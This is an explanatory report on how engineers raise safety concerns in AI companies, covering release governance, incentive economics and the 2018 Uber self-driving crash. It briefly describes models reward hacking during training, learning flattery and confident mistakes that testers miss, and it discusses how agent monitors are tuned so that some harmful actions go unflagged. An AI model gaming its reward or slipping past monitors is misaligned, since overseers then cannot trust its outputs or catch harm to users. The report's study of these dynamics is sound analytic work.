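# How engineers raise safety concerns in AI companies, and what decides whether they are heard

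## Who decides what in an AI company

AI companies develop systems such as chatbots, coding agents and image generators, and sell access to them or build them into other products. Each system is built around a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In this report, "engineer" means anyone who does technical work on AI systems, including research, and manages nobody. Engineers gather the data, run the training, write the tests and fix what breaks. Because they work closest to the model, they are often the first to notice that it behaves dangerously, or that a test everyone relies on measures the wrong thing, but they rarely make the final decision about what to do.

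An employee raises a concern by telling someone who could change a system, plan or practice that it is unsafe. That person can be hard to find, since whoever has the title may not control the decision. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is actual control over it, which often lies with whoever has the information. Suppose a chief executive has the right to approve a chatbot's launch and reads a one-page summary of the safety tests before signing. The chief executive has the formal authority, but the engineer who chose which results to include has much of the real authority.

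### One model from plan to release

Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic published a long system card (a public report on the model's training and testing) alongside it in 2026. Evidence about planning and release has to come from company policies and interviews with people who work in the industry.

Outsiders know least about planning, which involves choosing what kind of model to build, how much computing power to use and when the model should be ready. Typically, research leads and product managers (the staff who coordinate what a product team builds, and when) propose plans, and executives choose among them because executives control the money. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them staff who worked on AI ethics at technology and consulting companies. The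 interviewees described leaders who set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers who then decided how to divide the time and budget.

Executives also set targets at this stage. A target is a measured goal by which managers judge a team or a person, such as a ten per cent rise in monthly users by the end of the quarter. Some companies call the most important one their "North Star" metric, and it can shape an engineer's choices long before any safety question comes up. An engineer who objects to a plan can tell the team lead, and the plan is easier to change now because nobody has built anything yet. But safety specialists are often absent at this stage. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best results when they saw a product early in its design, but teams often called them in only after the model had finished training.

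Training has two main parts. In pretraining, Fable 5.1 learned from public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In post-training, Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant with the values set out in the company's "constitution" for its models. Both parts involve many small technical choices, such as which documents to filter out, which practice tasks to keep, and what to do about a task that rewards the model for cheating. Engineers propose most of these and settle many of them alone. Team leads decide the ones that take a lot of time or computing power, and a colleague who disagrees can usually say so in a code review or a team meeting.

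*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It argues that any record of who decided what should include the earlier ones that made the release inevitable, such as which training environments the company filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. If that is right, engineers have the most authority during training, well before anyone senior asks whether the model is safe. But each engineer controls only a few of these decisions, and makes them under a deadline someone else set.

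Much more senior people hold the formal power to halt training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, requires development to stop if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet that level. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. For less severe risks, work continues unless a manager intervenes.

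Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic's staff took snapshots of Fable 5.1 at various points during training and ran most of the tests themselves. Outside evaluators tried versions with and without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic then judged the model's risk level from the version it meant to release and the trend across earlier snapshots.

Test results count for most when the company has set release criteria, which are written conditions that a model must meet before the company releases it. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, if a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it offers the model to the public. Applying such a criterion takes judgment. At OpenAI, test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several departments,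 which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. A second report describes the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of release. The standard is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two competent people could read the same results and disagree.

The engineer who ran the test may have no part in that judgment. The safety team, whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's systems, may not either. Both supply evidence and can object to how others interpret it.

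### Who signs the release

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision to launch or hold back a model and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leaders appoint its members and chair, and can decide without it. The policy, which dates from April 2025, states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators published in May 2026, confirmed that this policy remained the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

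OpenAI's chief executive answers to the board of directors, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025). The board can also reverse a decision. In practice, its power depends on what the directors know. The committee can demand reports, but OpenAI's own leadership normally briefs it on the safety tests for major releases. The directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

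A clear procedure can still concentrate power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies against good practice in risk management, gives OpenAI 75 per cent for defining how it makes launch decisions and zero for a dedicated risk committee at management level.

At Anthropic, a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development and release decisions that depend on the company's risk assessments. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate and how it affects release plans. The board and the Long-Term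 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the danger.

All this concerns release to customers. A company can use a new model internally, to write code or run experiments, weeks or months earlier, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies make that decision. Some researchers suspect that internal rules for it are largely missing. The two policies above do apply to some internal use. OpenAI applies its framework to internal agents that are substantially more capable than any before them, and Anthropic promises that its next Risk Report will review internal deployments since the last one and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. Such a review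 may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to help an engineer stop the deployment being reviewed.

### Objecting and stopping

An engineer who gets no answer, or a bad one, can escalate the concern, which means taking it to someone with more authority than the last person who heard it. For example, an engineer might tell the team lead that a safety test has a bug, then write to the head of safety if the team lead prefers to fix it after launch. OpenAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it expects to detect safety incidents, along with automated monitoring and user complaints.

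OpenAI and Anthropic both give staff some means of raising informed safety concerns. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the safety framework or problems in how the company applies it. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular staff, and the chief executive sees the internal criticism before deciding. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the safety policy. They can do so anonymously and can report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

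These are rights to know, to comment and to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish such rights from the power to stop something. Stop authority is the right to halt work or a release without first getting a superior's agreement. Neither company's published procedure gives it to an engineer, and OpenAI's does not give it to the Safety Advisory Group either. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories, outside evaluators can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

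Engineers also have little direct control over the rules themselves. A process for reporting policy breaches is of limited use to someone who thinks the policy is too weak. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, executives, and holders of named senior posts such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel can propose changes to the governance framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. An engineer who wants a stricter release criterion has to persuade one of these people to propose it.

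### Laboratories, large companies and start-ups

OpenAI and Anthropic are research laboratories whose main product is the model, and the company's top leaders decide whether to release it. The formal chain is short, running from the people who test the model to an advisory group or a responsible officer, then to the chief executive and the board. An engineer may know the name of the person who will sign off on the release.

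In a large technology company, AI is one product line among many, and the chain of command is longer. An engineer may answer to a team lead, who works alongside a product manager, with directors and vice-presidents above them. These people disagree about who makes the decision. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports software engineers' accounts of the organisational incentives that limited what they could do. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) cites that study for the point that engineers regard product managers as the decision-makers they must convince. But in Smith and colleagues' own research, which included 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people, product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, and felt they had little independent authority to hold a product back. Most of these managers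 were not building frontier models, and people may understate their own power when asked about responsibility for harm. Even so, an engineer in such a company could spend weeks persuading a product manager who then has to persuade someone else.

The specialist ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed generally could not require a product team to change anything before launch. They needed a vice-president willing to get in the way of a colleague's product, and one former employee said that sometimes there was none. Frequent reorganisations made support harder to keep, because an ally in one team might be in another a few months later. One intern had three different bosses in three months.

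A start-up may have no layers between an engineer and the founders, who usually make the release decision themselves. Many start-ups build on a model trained by another company, so the founders decide how to use the model and what to check, but not how it is trained. There may be no safety team, no written release criteria and nobody to escalate to once the founders have said no. Quick access to the founders helps most with problems they also want fixed. Widder and colleagues, whose 115 survey respondents included 42 at firms with fewer than a hundred people, found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged an organisation's settled goals, which in a small firm are often the founders' own.

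### Two answers

One view is that engineers can have a good deal of influence over safety decisions that formally belong to someone else, because engineers are scarce. Companies compete hard for people who can train and test advanced models, and those people have knowledge that is hard to replace. An executive who overrules them on safety risks losing them, perhaps to a competitor. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work that treats software engineers as powerful for this reason, and the argument is presumably stronger for the few who can build a frontier model. On this view, engineers have more influence than the organisation chart shows, and their main problem is that they seldom use their bargaining power.

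The opposing answer is that targets and hierarchy determine what a company does, whatever individuals believe. Executives set launch dates and measures of success, and managers promote people who meet them. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, an engineer who slowed a launch to check for harm risked a promotion, even where colleagues were friendly and agreed that the issue mattered. On this view, a company could release much the same products whether its engineers were worried or indifferent. Widder and colleagues come closer to this answer, having found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved. But their participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns to report, so the study cannot show how often engineers fail. Few of the participants are likely to have had the market value of a leading AI researcher today.

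The two answers lead to different expectations about who gets heard. If decisions depend on engineers' scarcity, a concern from an engineer the company cannot easily replace should change decisions even when acting on it means missing a launch date or a revenue goal. If decisions depend on targets and hierarchy, that engineer should have little more influence than anyone else, and the concerns that succeed should mostly be those the company can act on without missing its targets.

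## How targets set at the top shape what engineers optimise

If targets and hierarchy determine what an AI company releases, it should be possible to trace a goal from the chief executive down to an engineer and see where safety loses priority. Researchers have studied different steps in that process at different companies, so the example below uses an invented company and cites evidence where it exists.

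### From a company goal to a training run

Suppose the executives of a company with a popular chatbot want it to lead the market. That aim is too vague to run a team on, so they set a target of increasing weekly users by 20 per cent this year. Product leaders then divide the target among teams. One team has to attract new users, and another has to get more existing users to return the following week. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described the same arrangement, with "North Star" metrics for the company and sub-metrics for each team. The executives presumably also want a chatbot that never recommends a lethal dose of a drug. But weekly users would hardly change if it did so once in a million conversations, so no team's target covers it.

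The engineers who train the model cannot wait months to find out whether users come back, so they need a score they can get overnight, such as how often paid testers prefer the new version's answers to the old version's. A tester who spends a minute comparing two answers will notice which is friendlier but may miss a wrong drug dose in one of them.

Engineers can then use the score in training. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, a program gives each of the model's answers a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If engineers build the reward from testers' preferences, the model gets better at producing whatever testers like, including flattery and confident mistakes that testers don't notice. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. The training algorithm uses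 only the reward, so it can't compensate for a badly chosen target with common sense, as an engineer could.

The launch date comes down the same chain. A fixed date affects safety testing most because much of the testing needs a nearly finished model. If training overruns by two weeks and the date doesn't move, the testers lose two weeks. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

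Managers also use the targets to decide whom to promote. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that it was a disaster for the company to block a launch without telling people how to move forward. In the survey, 37 per cent of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77 per cent named a lack of clarity about what responsibility means. Better incentives alone would therefore leave many people unsure what to do.

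At each step in this chain, someone replaced a broad aim with something countable, though nobody decided against safety. Harm is hard to count when it is rare, arrives late or falls on people who never use the product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with other high-risk technologies, describes a general pattern in which incentives shift effort from assessing a system's risks to making it work better, because people see risk assessment as a source of cost and delay.

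### An engineer with two tasks

Economists have a model of this problem. Earlier theories of pay mostly gave the employee a single task, and the main drawback of a bonus was that it made income depend on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gave the employee several tasks that compete for the same time, so a bonus for one also draws effort away from the rest. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his work as moving from narrow models of performance pay to a much broader view of incentives.

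In the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort benefits the company but has a personal cost to the employee. The company cannot see effort. For each task, it has either an imperfect measure or none, and it pays a fixed wage plus a set rate for each unit it measures. The employee chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus personal cost.

Suppose an engineer can do launch work, which brings a release closer, or safety work, such as searching for dangerous answers, and a unit of either is equally tiring. The yearly review gives 10 points for a unit of launch work and 4 for a unit of safety work, perhaps because managers can see a launch but can only guess at the harm that a good test prevented. Each unit of effort moved from safety to launches gains the engineer 6 points without making the work more tiring. The 4 points for safety therefore have no effect, and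 the engineer does only launch work, even if a unit of safety work is worth 20 to the company and a unit of launch work only 10.

The company could raise the 4 points if it had a good measure of safety work. If it has none, it can do better by awarding no points for anything. The engineer keeps adding effort to a task until the points for one more unit only just make up for how tiring it is. An extra unit is equally tiring in both tasks, so the engineer will do some of each only if both earn points at the same rate. Without a measure, the rate for safety work has to be zero, so if the company wants any safety work, the rate for launch work must be zero too.

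That advice depends on people doing some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. An engineer on a fixed salary gains nothing by favouring either task, and so is willing to divide the work as the company asks.

A made-up example shows how this can benefit the company. Suppose the engineer does eight units of work on a fixed salary and ten when offered points. The company needs four units of safety work, each worth 20, and gains nothing from more. Each unit of launch work is worth 10.

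| Points per unit (launch / safety) | Units of launch work | Units of safety work | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 4 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| None (fixed salary) | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| 10 / 10, with good measures of both | 6 | 4 | 140 |
| 10 / 11, with good measures of both | 0 | 10 | 80 |

With a fixed salary, the company loses two units of effort but is still better off. Equal points are better still, but they require a good measure of safety, and if safety earns even one point too many, engineers put all their effort into safety work that the company has no use for.

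Real tasks seldom compete so completely. Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete only in part, where the company can measure one of them and the employee does some of the other unrewarded. If the measure of launch work is perfect, the best rate for it is

*best launch rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*

B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of launch work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of safety work. The fraction expresses how strongly the two tasks compete. C₁₂ is how much a unit of launch work raises the cost of the next unit of safety work, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of safety work raises that same cost. If the fraction is one half, the best rate for launches is 10 − 20 × ½, which is zero. The company should then pay nothing extra for launches, even though it values them and can count them perfectly.

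### When weaker rewards do not help

The case for a fixed salary depends on how much work engineers do without a bonus. With the numbers in the table, an engineer who would do fewer than six units on a fixed salary is worth more to the company when offered the 10 points for launches, even though they then do no safety work.

Professional pride can also change the original result, in which all effort went to launches. If pride adds more than 6 points to the value an engineer places on each unit of safety work, it outweighs the gap between 10 and 4, and the safety work gets done. Bad incentives therefore do the most damage where pride is weak or the gap is wide, and the gap can be very wide when a promotion is at stake.

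Some launch work makes safety work easier. For example, a tool that records every chatbot failure helps engineers fix bugs before the deadline and find dangerous answers. In that case C₁₂ is negative, and the formula gives a higher rate for launches than their own value would justify, because rewarding launches also promotes safety.

Holmström and Milgrom also consider splitting the work between two people. They find that the company should give one person the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. This is an argument for a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on launches. This split works less well when the tasks are hard to separate. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that tried to hand all the ethics work to specialists, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to do it.

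Even a company that accepts the case for weaker rewards may be unable to adopt them, because it has to compete for staff. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole modelled employers competing for talented workers and found that competition drives up performance pay and shifts effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A shortage of engineers gives each one more power to object, but if the model fits AI companies, it also leads those companies to offer pay schemes under which engineers lose money by objecting.

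These results are theoretical and don't draw on data from AI companies. Holmström has applied the idea to industrial safety. According to MIT Sloan, he suggested that excessive rewards for output may have led to safety compromises before the Gulf oil spill, and added that the employees in such cases are not evil.

### Kerr's folly and Goodhart's law

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the same mistake in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was a university that hopes for good teaching but promotes professors for their publications. Kerr blamed managers' fascination with objective measures and their habit of rewarding whatever is most visible. An AI company that hopes for careful testing but promotes people for launches fits his description.

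*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) disputes that such rewards are folly. It argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do so. An AI company might reward product teams for speed because it employs a safety team to slow them down. This works only if the safety team has enough power to push back, which most of the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study lacked.

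Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which the measure itself becomes misleading. In the example of the two tasks, the count of launch work stays accurate but safety gets neglected. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a high score on a coding test may be good evidence that a model is useful to programmers, until engineers start training models on questions that closely resemble the test. Scores then rise faster than usefulness. Holmström and Milgrom mention a more blatant case from 1989, in which a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own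 performance rating.

Both failures can happen in training too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to reward hacking, with the AI system in place of the employee. It points out that in AI, the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent. An engineer may never learn what a manager really rewards, but can often read the code that computes a model's reward and look for what it leaves out.

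### What ethics staff reported, and what has changed

Ali and colleagues' study is still the closest look at how these pressures feel from inside companies, though it is now a historical record. The researchers attended industry talks and workshops in 2022 and published in 2023. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most interviewees worked or had worked at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, and four were machine-learning staff with no ethics role. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed the people with the most sensitive stories.

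Ali and colleagues identified launches, metrics and reorganisations as barriers. Launches were a barrier mostly because of time pressure. One interviewee recalled teams telling her that they had no time to spare and had to get to launch.

At one company that depended on keeping users engaged, metrics put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow things down. An intern there had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity unchecked than by adding friction to limit it. That meant predicting the future from poorly collected data, and he never saw anyone manage it, so the company carried on as before.

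Some product teams also assumed that any safeguard would make their model less accurate or reduce revenue. A trust and safety worker whom the study calls Dave often met this worry, but said the recommendations did not make models worse in practice. This is one person's account, and he had an interest in defending the advice. Some safeguards surely do make a model less useful, as when a filter blocks harmless questions along with dangerous ones. Still, his experience suggests that teams sometimes reject a safeguard because of a loss that nobody has measured.

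Reorganisations separated ethics staff from their allies and also made companies lose knowledge. The same intern thought companies tested organisation charts the way they tested website changes, keeping whatever seemed to improve the metrics. The people around him changed so often that he had trouble finding out what earlier teams had tried. Trust between teams and memory of past failures are valuable to a company, but, like safety, they don't appear in anyone's quarterly figures.

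In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy and safety, among other things. Few participants had used tools for checking whether a model was fair before 2022, but many have used them routinely since 2023. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe leading firms that require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment, and more staff with dedicated roles. Yet more than 120 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups have more trouble supporting it than large companies.

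The figure of 120 is the number of studies, not companies, and people who volunteer for an interview about responsible AI may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies also cover health care, finance and retail, so their findings may not apply well to the leading AI laboratories. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them inside knowledge but may make them reluctant to be harsh. Still, interviewees in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also described professional cultures that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. Companies have added staff, tools and procedures since Ali and colleagues' interviews, but there is little sign that they have changed what they reward most.

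### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

If targets are this powerful, a company might act irresponsibly even though everyone who works there is responsible.

Risks that might each be defensible can add up to a large one. Suppose a release depends on 100 decisions by different engineers, and each engineer accepts a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw because eliminating that risk would delay everyone else. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the release contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. No one chose that overall risk, and no one may know about it unless someone is responsible for adding up the individual risks.

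People also trust that colleagues have already dealt with a problem. Smith and colleagues interviewed product managers, some of whom, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was making sure the company used AI responsibly. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool. That trust can be misplaced. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company.

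An engineer who acts alone often achieves little. One who delays a launch for another week of tests is marked down, and if a colleague steps in and launches on time, users get the same product and the colleague gets the promotion. An engineer may also think it better for their company to keep competing than to leave the market to a less careful rival. People at several rival companies can all believe this about each other, but some of them must be wrong.

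*Beyond the Algorithm* supports this view, concluding that ethical failures in AI development come less from individual indifference than from organisational pressures, including deadlines that narrow people's moral reasoning. But it relies on what practitioners said about their own profession, so it may understate indifference, since few people would blame their failures on not caring.

The argument is weakest for executives, who are employees too and choose the targets. If they could choose safer targets and do not, then not everyone in the company is responsible. Executives seem to have some room to choose, even if investors and competitors constrain them much as executives constrain engineers. In Smith and colleagues' survey, the odds that a respondent had adopted a given responsible practice were roughly two to four times as high where leaders were committed to it. That is only a correlation,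 and people who already care about responsible AI may be quicker to notice that their leaders do.

Doing one's own task conscientiously is not enough when safety work would delay a launch. Smith and colleagues' figures fit this. About 80 per cent of respondents had taken at least one responsible step, most commonly protecting private data (47 per cent). Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and takes far more time and skill. Some of the difference may reflect what product staff see as their job. If responsible employees also found out what happened to their work and objected when the whole product looked unsafe, a company full of them would hear many objections at once and might well change course.

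### Making safety a target

A company can include safety in its targets too. Dave was once told that getting the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the North Star metrics would change everything. In the table above, the best outcome came from rewarding launches and safety equally. Smith and colleagues found that clear incentives were associated with higher odds of audits, bias tests and adversarial testing. The link was not statistically significant for steps that take less effort, such as protecting data, as one would expect if people need a reward only for the more demanding work.

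But engineers can game a safety target like any other. A team with a target of fewer safety incidents can meet it by reporting fewer. A target for the number of tests completed encourages quick and easy tests. If the target is the share of dangerous requests on a fixed list that a model refuses, engineers can train the model on that list and leave it just as likely to answer the same requests in different words. Engineers can do all of this in good faith, since under a deadline they may believe that a better score means a safer model.

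There is some evidence of this from fairness testing. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. Other workers feared that, with so little time and staff, their checks were turning into box-ticking. Ali and colleagues' interviewees met a milder form of the problem when they recommended fairness tools. Engineers asked them what score to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no good answer. A threshold would have given the engineers a target, but also a point at which to stop looking for problems.

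A company can make gaming harder in several ways. A separate team can write new tests for each release and keep them secret from the engineers who train the model. The company can also make sure that testers' pay and promotion do not depend on the results. For work that is hard to measure, Holmström and Milgrom suggest restricting the competing activity instead of rewarding the desired one, as when an employer bans private business during working hours. An AI company could similarly set a minimum testing period, for example four weeks, during which nobody can launch the model. Engineers could then not launch any sooner by rushing the tests. This would delay launches, and the company would still have to make sure that people spent the four weeks on tests that the model might fail.

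## Cases in which speed, user approval or task performance competed with safety

Many AI products are now agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages instead of only answering questions. A company can run a second program, called a monitor, that checks each of an agent's actions and holds back any that seem harmful until a person has reviewed them. Monitors miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones, and a team's targets influence which of these mistakes it tries hardest to reduce.

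Suppose a monitor screens a million actions in a month, 100 of them harmful. It catches 90 of those, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions. Because nearly all the actions are harmless, that comes to about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 840 hours a month.

The engineers could loosen the monitor so that an action has to look more suspicious before the monitor flags it.

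| Setting | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | about 840 |
| Loose | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | about 90 |

A team judged on how quickly its agents finish will want the loose setting. It saves about 750 hours a month, and everyone notices immediately that the agents no longer wait for approval. The 30 extra harmful actions aren't flagged, so the team may never hear of them unless a customer complains.

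The loose setting is sometimes the right choice. It saves 25 hours for each extra harmful action it lets through. The company is better off if a typical harmful action deletes a file that someone can restore in an hour, but not if one of the 30 publishes a hospital's patient records. False alarms are also dangerous, since a person who has approved 100 harmless actions in a row may approve the next without reading it. Engineers who loosen a monitor can therefore honestly give safety as their reason, even when a deadline also influenced them.

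### Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

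Uber's self-driving unit judged its progress partly by how far the cars drove without human help. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that the cars had trouble meeting a goal of 13 miles per operator intervention, while Waymo, a competitor, reported more than 5,500. The unit also began to aim for smooth rides. BuzzFeed News' *My Not Too Fast, Not Too Furious Ride In A Self-Driving Uber* describes how a reporter had felt carsick in one of Uber's cars because it kept braking hard. A 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, reported that a November 2017 product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. The unit's leaders also planned a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and feared that he might close the unit. Neither mileage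 nor smoothness showed how often the car would fail to brake for a real person.

Like the monitor, the braking software sometimes detected a hazard where there was none, and a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash behind it. Uber therefore added a delay. If the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed, the software held back all braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The operator could take over during that second but got no warning that the delay had begun. If braking within the limits could prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

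The sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, and the one-second delay began. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

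Removing the delay would not have been enough to save Herzberg. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so an extra second of braking would take only about 6 miles per hour off the car's speed. The car was a modified Volvo, and its built-in emergency braking was a better safeguard. Uber had set this to switch off whenever its own software was driving, for technical reasons rather than comfort. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

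Engineers disagreed about braking. According to Business Insider, some who had been fixing safety problems were aghast at the smoothness target. But two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by e-mail that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres, and argued that this was safer. They wrote that sudden braking or swerving was dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Their argument had some support in the NTSB's count of 37 earlier crashes and incidents while Uber's software was driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended Uber's car, though the report does not connect these to needless braking.

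Gentler braking would also have made the ride more comfortable. Employees told Matousek and Bort (*Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*) that wanting to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The only reason Uber gave the NTSB was false alarms. The two-day gap suggests that the smoothness target played some part, but the engineers may have believed everything they wrote in their e-mail.

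The best-known objection came from Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the road tests. On 13 March, five days before the crash, he e-mailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news outlet, published the e-mail that December. Miller wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents that caused damage, and that these happened on almost half the days in February. He thought that one collision for every 15,000 miles was too many, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He added that operators who repeatedly drove badly rarely lost their jobs, and that some seemed to lack proper training. He also described a car that had driven several metres along a pavement, which he said colleagues essentially ignored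 until he spoke up. Gizmodo reported that he would have expected managers at Waymo, where he had worked before, to ground the whole fleet for weeks.

The rate of damage Miller described looks high compared with the 37 incidents the NTSB counted in about a year and a half. Both figures may be right, because the NTSB counted only incidents that happened while the software was driving, and Miller may have included others. The Information said that 20 current and former employees had corroborated what he wrote.

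Meyhofer and his senior managers had the power to stop the tests, but the tests continued. The executives reportedly did not reply to Miller, although his own superior told him that the team would look into the matter. Miller left Uber three days after sending the e-mail, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019), and later criticised the industry for measuring progress by miles driven between human interventions. Five days was little time to investigate a complaint like his, but the managers could have grounded the cars during an investigation with a single decision. Making that decision was nobody's main job. The unit had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

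The unit had also weakened the safeguard that the braking delay relied on, the human operator. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But the NTSB also noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. The NTSB listed poor oversight of operators, which Miller had warned about, among the contributing factors.

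Uber stopped its road tests the next day. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had put a second person back in each car and set up a separate safety department. Any employee could now request a halt to testing, which was weaker than stop authority because someone else still had to agree. The company also ended bonuses for reaching milestones and told Business Insider that only a few people had received them.

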